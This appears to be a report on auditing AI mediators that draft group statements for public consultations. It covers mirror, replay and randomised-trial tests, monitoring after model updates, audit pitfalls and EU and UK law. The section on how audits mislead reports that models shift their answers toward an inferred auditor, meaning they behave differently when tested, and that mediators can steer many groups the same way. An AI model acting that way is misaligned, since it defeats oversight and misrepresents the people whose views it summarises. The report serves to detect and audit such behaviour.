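Even in towns where residents do their own talking, a developer could use agents as stand-ins, showing them slanted drafts to find out cheaply whether real residents would accept them. But agents may agree far too readily for this purpose. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) found excessive agreement when replaying 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao created one agent for each participant and gave it that person's initial answer.

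Among the 45 groups where every human participant had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement. The agent groups did so 85% of the time when the model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, answered in chat mode, and 96% of the time when it reasoned at length first. Discussion added little to agreement in the reasoning mode. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, 91% of the groups still agreed, compared with 31% in chat mode.

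Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words so that a model could not simply recall the famous solution. Nearly all of the reasoning groups still agreed, but 74% of them settled on a wrong answer.

Agents may behave differently on a logic puzzle, which has a correct solution, than on a question that has none. Shao mentions a subjective task on which agent groups converged too little. Simulated residents could therefore converge too much or too little, and a council can't use them to learn whether its real residents would accept, correct or ignore a slanted draft.

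## How to audit a mediator that many groups use

A council can test the mediator even without reliable stand-ins for its residents. The easiest tests need only written opinions, so an auditor can run them before any resident takes part, but the strongest test needs hundreds of real groups. All of the tests adapt standard statistical methods, and nobody appears to have applied the full set to an AI mediator.

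| Test | Main cost | What it can detect | What it misses | Closest use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror test | A few hours of computing | A lean towards one side of a question | How people respond to the text | A balanced test of one feature on X |
| Replay test | Computing, plus human writers | Differences between mediators' texts | A slant they all share, unless humans write a reference | Comparisons of drafting methods |
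| Randomised trial | Hundreds of groups per mediator | Changes in what groups conclude | Small effects | Trials of AI facilitators in groups of three |
| Monitoring | A small but continuing effort | Sudden changes after an update | A slant present from the start | A one-off test of Grok's instructions |

### The mirror test

In a mirror test, the auditor gives the mediator a group's opinions, then gives it the same group with every stance reversed. An even-handed mediator should write opposite statements. Suppose that on a scale from −1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour), the original group's statement scores +0.50 and the mirror group's scores −0.30. The slant is half the sum:

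slant = (0.50 + (−0.30)) / 2 = +0.10

Half the difference, 0.40, is the part of the score that depends on the group's own views. Without the slant, the two statements would have scored +0.40 and −0.40.

An auditor should report both the slant and how much the mediator narrows the gap between opposed groups. Suppose one group's opinions average +0.80 and its mirror image's average −0.80, while the mediator's statements for them score +0.40 and −0.40. The slant is zero, but the mediator has halved the distance between a town that favours the charge per mile and one that opposes it. Some moderation is natural in a statement of common ground, but a mediator with zero slant can still make every town's conclusion look alike.

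A single pair is weak evidence because the drafts and their scores vary from run to run. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.2, the slant estimated from one pair has a standard error of 0.14, which is larger than the slant itself. With 100 pairs, the standard error falls to 0.014.

Reversing a real argument is the hard part. For example, a resident may oppose the charge because her village has no bus. The reversed argument would support the charge because the village has a bus, which is a weaker reason and also false. A language model could write a more natural reversal, but its own bias might affect the test.

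Mirror groups built from real opinions are probably better, because nobody has to invent an argument. The auditor draws four supporters and one opponent at random from a pool of residents, then four opponents and one supporter from the same pool, and repeats this many times. But if the supporters in the pool happen to write more persuasively than the opponents, a faithful mediator will appear slanted towards them, so people from both sides should first rate the arguments' strength.

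The auditor can also keep the opinions the same and reverse the question, asking whether the country should reject a charge per mile instead of whether it should introduce one. This detects a mediator that tends to accept the premise of whatever it is asked. That tendency was one possible explanation for the five shifts towards "yes" in the virtual citizens' assembly.

Mirror tests work best on questions of value, because on questions of fact they can count a correction as a slant. This would happen if many opponents of the charge believed it would double the cost of every journey, and the mediator left that claim out because it is false.

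The audit of Grok by Tsirtsis and colleagues comes closest to a mirror test in practice. They balanced pro-choice posts against pro-life ones and used at most one post per account. Besides the gap in how often Grok supported the writer, they found a gap of 4 percentage points (95% interval, 1 to 8) in how often it contradicted the writer, which also favored the pro-life side. But the two sets of posts came from different people and weren't reversals of each other, so differences between the posts may explain part of both gaps. Their comparison of Grok's guidelines avoids this problem because it used the same posts each time.

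Position scores can't show whether a mediator keeps adding the same idea regardless of what participants wrote. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a check called knockout regeneration. The auditor picks a clause in a statement, removes the opinions that seem to have inspired it, and has the mediator write the statement again. If a promise of more buses still appears in eight runs out of ten after the auditor has removed every opinion about buses, the mediator is supplying it. Finding the same clause in thirty of the forty towns would be stronger evidence that the mediator steers groups the same way than a small difference in position scores. The paper presents the check as part of a blueprint for others to test, so the check's reliability is unknown.

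### The replay test

In a replay test, the auditor runs the recorded inputs of past groups through several mediators and compares the resulting statements. Because every mediator receives the same opinions, the auditor can tell how much of the variation between statements comes from the group, the mediator and chance. The invented scores below are averages over many runs.

| | Mediator 1 | Mediator 2 | Mediator 3 | Human writers |
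|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Town B | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Town C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The towns' averages across the three AI mediators are 0.40, 0.00 and 0.20, a variance of 0.04. The mediators' averages have a variance of 0.01. If single runs vary around these figures with a standard deviation of 0.1, chance adds another 0.01. In that case, about two-thirds of the variation between individual statements comes from the towns, a sixth from the choice of mediator and a sixth from chance.

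In real data, a mediator may also lean one way in villages and the other way in cities. An auditor needs repeated runs per town to tell this from chance.

All three mediators lean towards the charge, but comparing them only with one another can't show this, however many towns the auditor replays. Mediator 2's statements score 0.20 higher than the human ones in every town, yet an auditor who looked only at the AI columns would probably call it neutral because it sits exactly in the middle of the three. In a real example from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, all the models served self-described minorities less well, which a ranking of the models would have hidden.

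The writers of the human reference should not see the AI drafts first, and each town should have several writers, because people disagree about how to read a set of opinions. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that, on a review of the water industry, Consult had F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against human reviewers, while human reviewers scored 0.74 against each other. The F1 score combines the share of the tool's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect match.

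If individual writers' statements vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, an auditor using three independent writers for each of forty towns could estimate the average reference to within about 0.04, which is precise enough to detect a slant of 0.10. But writers with the same training may share a slant, so the auditor should recruit them from both sides of the question.

Human judgments are a weaker check on a machine's output when the reviewers have seen that output first. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* tested a British tool that sorts consultation responses into themes in two ways. In a blind test, evaluators compared the tool's output with analyses that people had made separately. In a live pilot, reviewers amended the tool's output, and evaluators compared the original with the amended version. People often leave a theme in place even if they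 would not have chosen it themselves, so agreement in the pilot could overstate the tool's accuracy.

Anyone could replay the Habermas Machine's public records with another mediator, although newer models may have seen them in training. Only the opening round replays properly, because the members wrote their critiques about the machine's first draft. A complaint that it "goes too far" may make no sense when applied to another mediator's draft. Because the members never saw that other draft, a replay can show that two mediators write different statements but not that people would have ended up with different views.

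### A randomised trial

To learn whether a mediator changes what groups conclude, organisers have to assign real groups at random to the arms of a trial. A full trial would have four arms, all given the same questions: the system under audit, another AI system, human mediators, and no mediator. None of the experiments with human groups described so far includes all four.

For a comparison of two arms at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of groups is

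groups per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

If the change in average support varies across groups with a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, detecting a 5-point mediator effect takes about 250 groups per arm, and detecting a 10-point effect takes 63.

| Difference to detect | Groups per arm if changes have a standard deviation of 10 points | Groups per arm if it is 20 points |
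|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 393 | 1,570 |
| 5 points | 63 | 252 |
| 10 points | 16 | 63 |

Four arms of 250 groups with five members each would need 5,000 people. That is a large but realistic trial, since the Habermas Machine experiments involved 5,734. Forty towns are far too few. With twenty towns in each of two arms and a standard deviation of 20 points, organisers could reliably detect only a difference of about 18 points or more. The 6-point gap between the two sets of towns in the opening example could easily be due to chance.

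Organisers can recruit fewer groups by giving each group several questions, each with a different mediator, in random order. Even if a group's changes on two questions are unrelated, the group supplies two results instead of one, so a comparison that needed about 500 groups split between two arms needs about 250 in all. The risk is that one mediator's influence carries over into the next discussion.

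Parisi and colleagues used this kind of design in their charity experiment, and their recruitment shows why organisers should allow for dropouts. By their formula, the comparison of three models needed 86 groups and the comparison of prompts needed 264. They recruited enough people for both, but excluded any group that lost a member, which left 68 and 225. Their chance of detecting effects of the planned size therefore fell from 80% to roughly 70%. They had also based the required numbers on agreement within groups, not on the shift in money between charities.

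They left out human facilitators because of the cost and because using one fixed facilitator removes the differences between individuals. But organisers auditing a shared mediator also need to know about those differences. If 25 human mediators each serve ten groups, and results from groups with the same mediator have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the average result across the human-mediated groups rises by 45%. To get the same precision, the human arm then needs either 45% more groups, still at ten per mediator, or more mediators with fewer groups each.

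Organisers should compare how widely the groups' final positions are spread, as well as average support, because a mediator that draws every town towards the middle may leave the national average unchanged. Comparing spreads takes more data than comparing averages. If final positions roughly follow a bell curve, detecting a 13% reduction in their standard deviation takes about 400 groups per arm.

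A supplier might run a small trial, find no significant effect and announce that its mediator is neutral. Organisers can prevent this by setting the largest effect they would tolerate and requiring evidence that the real effect is smaller. If the limit is 5 points in either direction and the standard deviation is 20 points, a trial needs about 275 groups per arm to have an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero. A trial with ten groups could not pass even if the mediator were completely neutral.

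### Monitoring after updates

A trial tests one version of a mediator, which the supplier may replace a month later. If many unrelated groups use the same system, an update that changes its slant should show up in all of them at once. Auditors can monitor for this by recording a few measures for every group and checking whether they jump when the version changes.

Since the groups discuss different subjects, the measure has to apply to all of them. It could be the agree bias from the virtual citizens' assembly. For example, 100 groups a month might use the mediator, on subjects from parking to social care, with an average agree bias of 0.50 before an update and 0.60 after it. If the standard deviation between groups is 0.25, the change has a standard error of 0.035, so chance alone would rarely produce a rise of 0.10. But if the agree bias also rose by 0.08 among groups that used another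 supplier's mediator, the news or a different mix of questions is a more likely cause than the update.

A more sensitive method is to run the same set of past groups through each new version. Because the inputs never change, any shift beyond chance comes from the update. The auditor should keep the set private, or developers might tune the mediator to do well on it. Better still, the supplier could run each update as a small trial by giving it to a random half of the towns a month early.

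There seems to be no published example of such monitoring for a group mediator, but there are signs that it is needed. The programming error in Polis went unnoticed for more than a year. In the audit of Grok, a single guideline changed the result, so suppliers should report changes to instructions as well as new models. Suppliers can also withdraw a system before anyone finishes studying it. LinkedIn's tool for improving posts had been available for more than two years when the company withdrew it, shortly after Tsirtsis and colleagues submitted their paper.

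Besides continuous checks, Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing members the reward model's prediction of how they would rank the candidate statements, so that they can correct it. A group could then catch an error immediately, and if members in many towns corrected the same kind of prediction, organisers would know the problem was general.

### How an audit can mislead

The scoring model may share the mediator's slant. If the mediator adds 0.10 to every statement and the scoring model treats texts at +0.10 as neutral, the audit will miss the slant. Scoring with a second model helps a little. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* scored its statements with Gemma, which had written them, and again with Llama, a model from another company. A simple method that picks the best of several drafts scored higher than the rebuilt Habermas Machine with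 both models, so the ranking did not depend on Gemma scoring its own writing. But two models with similar training can share a bias. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recommends human raters, partly because a study with 2,000 expert evaluations found that AI judges consistently overrated the answers of other models. An auditor could have people from both camps score a random sample of statements and compare their scores with the scoring model's.

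A model may also adapt its answers to whoever appears to be testing it. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), tests of political bias pick up this sycophancy. The paper's test items include questionnaire statements such as "Good parents sometimes have to spank their children", which a model can probably distinguish from an ordinary request. Test groups should therefore look like real groups and reach the mediator through the same channel as they do.

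Participants' satisfaction is not evidence that a mediator is neutral. In the charity experiment, Parisi and colleagues found that people reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitator shifted the money. They add that developers often train and select models by human preference, which may reward a facilitator for seeming helpful even if it doesn't improve the result.

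Simulated participants like Shao's agree too readily to replace a trial with real people, but they can help find software faults before the trial starts.

Testing many outcomes produces false alarms. If a mediator has no effect on any of 20 independent questions, the chance that at least one result is significant at the 5% level is 64%. Requiring a P value below 0.0025 for each question lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the sample needed to detect a 5-point effect from about 250 groups per arm to about 480. Auditors can keep the sample smaller by naming one or two main questions in advance, treating the rest as exploratory, and testing any surprising result on new groups.

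An audit can also miss a tool's bias toward one conclusion by testing for a different kind of bias. The Department for Transport checked whether its tool was less accurate for people with certain protected characteristics. This matters because a language model may do worse on responses in poor English or slang, a risk that Computer Weekly quotes from the department's report. But suppose a tool drops a fifth of all objections to a road charge and none of the arguments in favour. If men and women, old and young, object equally often, the tool will be equally accurate for each group and will pass. The department also developed the tool with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and the two evaluated it themselves, so an outside auditor should repeat the evaluation.

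### Records and access

To run a mirror test, an auditor only needs to be able to send opinions to the mediator many times. A replay requires the original opinions in the order the software received them, along with the question, the background material and the statements shown to the group. For a drafting system like the Habermas Machine, the auditor should also have the candidate statements that members never saw and the predicted rankings used to eliminate them. Without these, the auditor can't tell whether a missing position was never drafted or was drafted and then lost the simulated election.

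The auditor also needs a record of the model version, full instructions and randomness settings used in each session, and a way to rerun old versions. The audit of Grok, for example, depended on X's published instructions. To measure effects on people, the auditor needs every member's ratings before and after deliberation, including those of people who dropped out. Political opinions are sensitive, so organisers may prefer to let the auditor analyse the data on the organisers' computers instead of releasing it.

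### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those intended to influence elections, referendums or voting behaviour. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* includes in this category chatbots that promote a candidate or policy and applications that recommend a party to a voter. It excludes tools that present research on public opinion and are not meant to influence elections. None of its examples is a mediator for public deliberation.

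The Commission's draft guidelines say a system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it", according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*. A mediator for an ordinary council consultation therefore probably isn't high-risk, even if it shifts opinion, but one that advised residents how to vote in a referendum on the charge per mile probably would be. The Act also covers some systems used in alternative dispute resolution. These might include an AI mediator in a formal legal dispute, but a public policy discussion isn't a legal dispute. The European Partnership for Democracy expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026, and the high-risk rules apply to standalone systems from December 2027.

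Some transparency duties already apply. Since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission explains, providers have had to design their systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, these matters include politics and public administration, and the review must be substantive. The guidelines take effect only once they are formally adopted in all the EU's languages. The European Commission (2026) put the text up for approval in July but left formal adoption for a later date.

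A published group statement would seem to fall under this labelling duty. It is unclear whether the members' own vote would count as human review, but a label would probably be unnecessary if a council officer checked the text properly and took responsibility for it. Even with a label, readers would learn only that an AI wrote the text, not that the same AI wrote the statements of thirty-nine other towns.

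Other European rules offer auditors little help. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their testing, but Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether this includes tests for a tendency to nudge opinionated texts in one direction. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access, but only if they have at least 45 million monthly users, far more than any council's consultation site will have.

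In Britain, The Consultation Institute's *AI and Code Framing* notes that consultations often inform decisions that people can challenge in court. It says that the use of AI must meet standards of fairness and follow the government's Algorithmic Transparency Reporting Standard, under which public bodies publish descriptions of their tools. One such description, *Consult*, from the British technology department (DSIT), says that civil servants review the tool's output and check the quality of what they use. It adds that there is no appeals process because the tool makes no decisions. A respondent whose objection was left out would have to discover the omission and then complain to the department that ran the consultation.

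Hiring law is more specific. New York City requires audits of certain hiring tools and the publication of impact ratios, as *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes. The American "four-fifths" rule compares selection rates between protected groups. An auditor could use a similar ratio for arguments. If the forty statements kept 80% of the distinct arguments for a charge and 60% of those against, the ratio would be 0.75. Because that is below four-fifths, the auditor would investigate. People would still have to agree on what counts as a distinct argument.

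There appears to be no standard procurement clause for AI mediators, so a council that wants these tests should write them into its contract. It could require notice of every change to the model or instructions, continued access to old versions for a period, complete logs, and the right to publish audit results. Councils that buy together would have more bargaining power and could share the cost of the human reference.

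### Remedies and their costs

Using several mediators helps only to the extent that their slants differ. Suppose that every mediator raises support by 4 points and also has its own slant, typically 3 points in either direction. With one mediator for all forty towns, the typical error in the national average is 5 points. Dividing the towns among five mediators reduces it to 4.2, and adding more suppliers cannot bring it below 4. The editing tests, in which nine models mostly leaned the same way, suggest that a shared slant is a realistic concern. Each supplier also needs its own contract, security checks and audit. But assigning the mediators at random lets organisers keep comparing them with little extra effort, which may be worth more than the modest reduction in error.

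Organisers can instead show each group statements from different mediators side by side. In the earlier example, a mediator that offered only statements from 6 to 9 led both Group A and Group B to choose 6. If a second mediator offers statements from 1 to 4, Group B returns to its preferred 4. Group A still can't choose its preferred 5 and is tied between 4 and 6, but it no longer has to move towards the charge. A second mediator can thus restore most of a group's freedom to choose if it leans the opposite way from the first, but not if it leans the same way.

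*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers members' preferences instead of asking for them. Showing members more rival statements therefore also gives them back some of the choice. The main drawback is the extra reading time. A 126-word statement takes about half a minute to read, so four more add about two minutes to each round. Nobody has yet tested whether rival statements from different suppliers reduce a slant in real groups.

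Offering groups a human-drafted statement alongside the machine's protects against slants that all AI mediators share. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that human mediators took several minutes to write a statement that the machine produced in seconds. At ten minutes a draft, two drafts for each of forty towns would take about 13 hours, which is manageable for a national consultation. The human draft would also have a real chance of winning, because participants in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred the human statement 44% of the time. Organisers could save money by adding a human draft in only a random fifth of groups. They could then track how often it wins, since a sudden rise after an update to the machine would suggest that the machine's statements had become less representative.

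Tessler, Evans and colleagues also suggest that a human facilitator could edit the AI's draft before the group sees it. This is cheaper. However, an editor who starts from a slanted draft may correct its errors but leave its framing in place.

Human checking afterwards is harder to scale. On the water review, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking its work (Horton, 2025). If that was the total for all the experts, they had 1.6 seconds per response and can't have read them all. The OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes another government project in which people still read and checked every response. Reading 50,000 responses at half a minute each would take more than 400 hours. Nesta, a British innovation charity, found that members of the public wanted more human checking on sensitive and local issues. They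 also worried that a model from an American company might be politically biased. A sensible compromise would be to read every response on a subject like asylum and a random sample on a subject like parking.

Publishing the individual opinions beside the group statement lets anyone check the statement against them. Eight opinions of 65 words add about 520 words to a town's report, or about 21,000 for all forty towns. A journalist or campaigner could read that in an afternoon and notice that the villagers' complaint about buses appears in twelve towns' opinions but in none of their statements. But people may write less frankly if they expect publication, whereas private mediation frees them from worrying about what others think. Organisers could remove names and let people opt out, although in a village of 200 a few details may identify someone. There is no direct evidence that readers would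 spot a slant this way. The opinions also can't replace a mediator, since the groups that only read one another's opinions in the Habermas Machine experiments came no closer to agreement.

For very large groups, Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose merging statements in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten. The mediator would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everyone. People could inspect the statements at every stage, which is much easier than checking one summary of a thousand opinions. But if the same mediator works at all three stages, it can add its slant three times. If it moved each text a tenth of the way towards its own neutral position, the final statement would end up 27% of the way there. Using a different mediator at each stage, or human writers for the ten clusters, would reduce this risk and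 require only a few more drafts.
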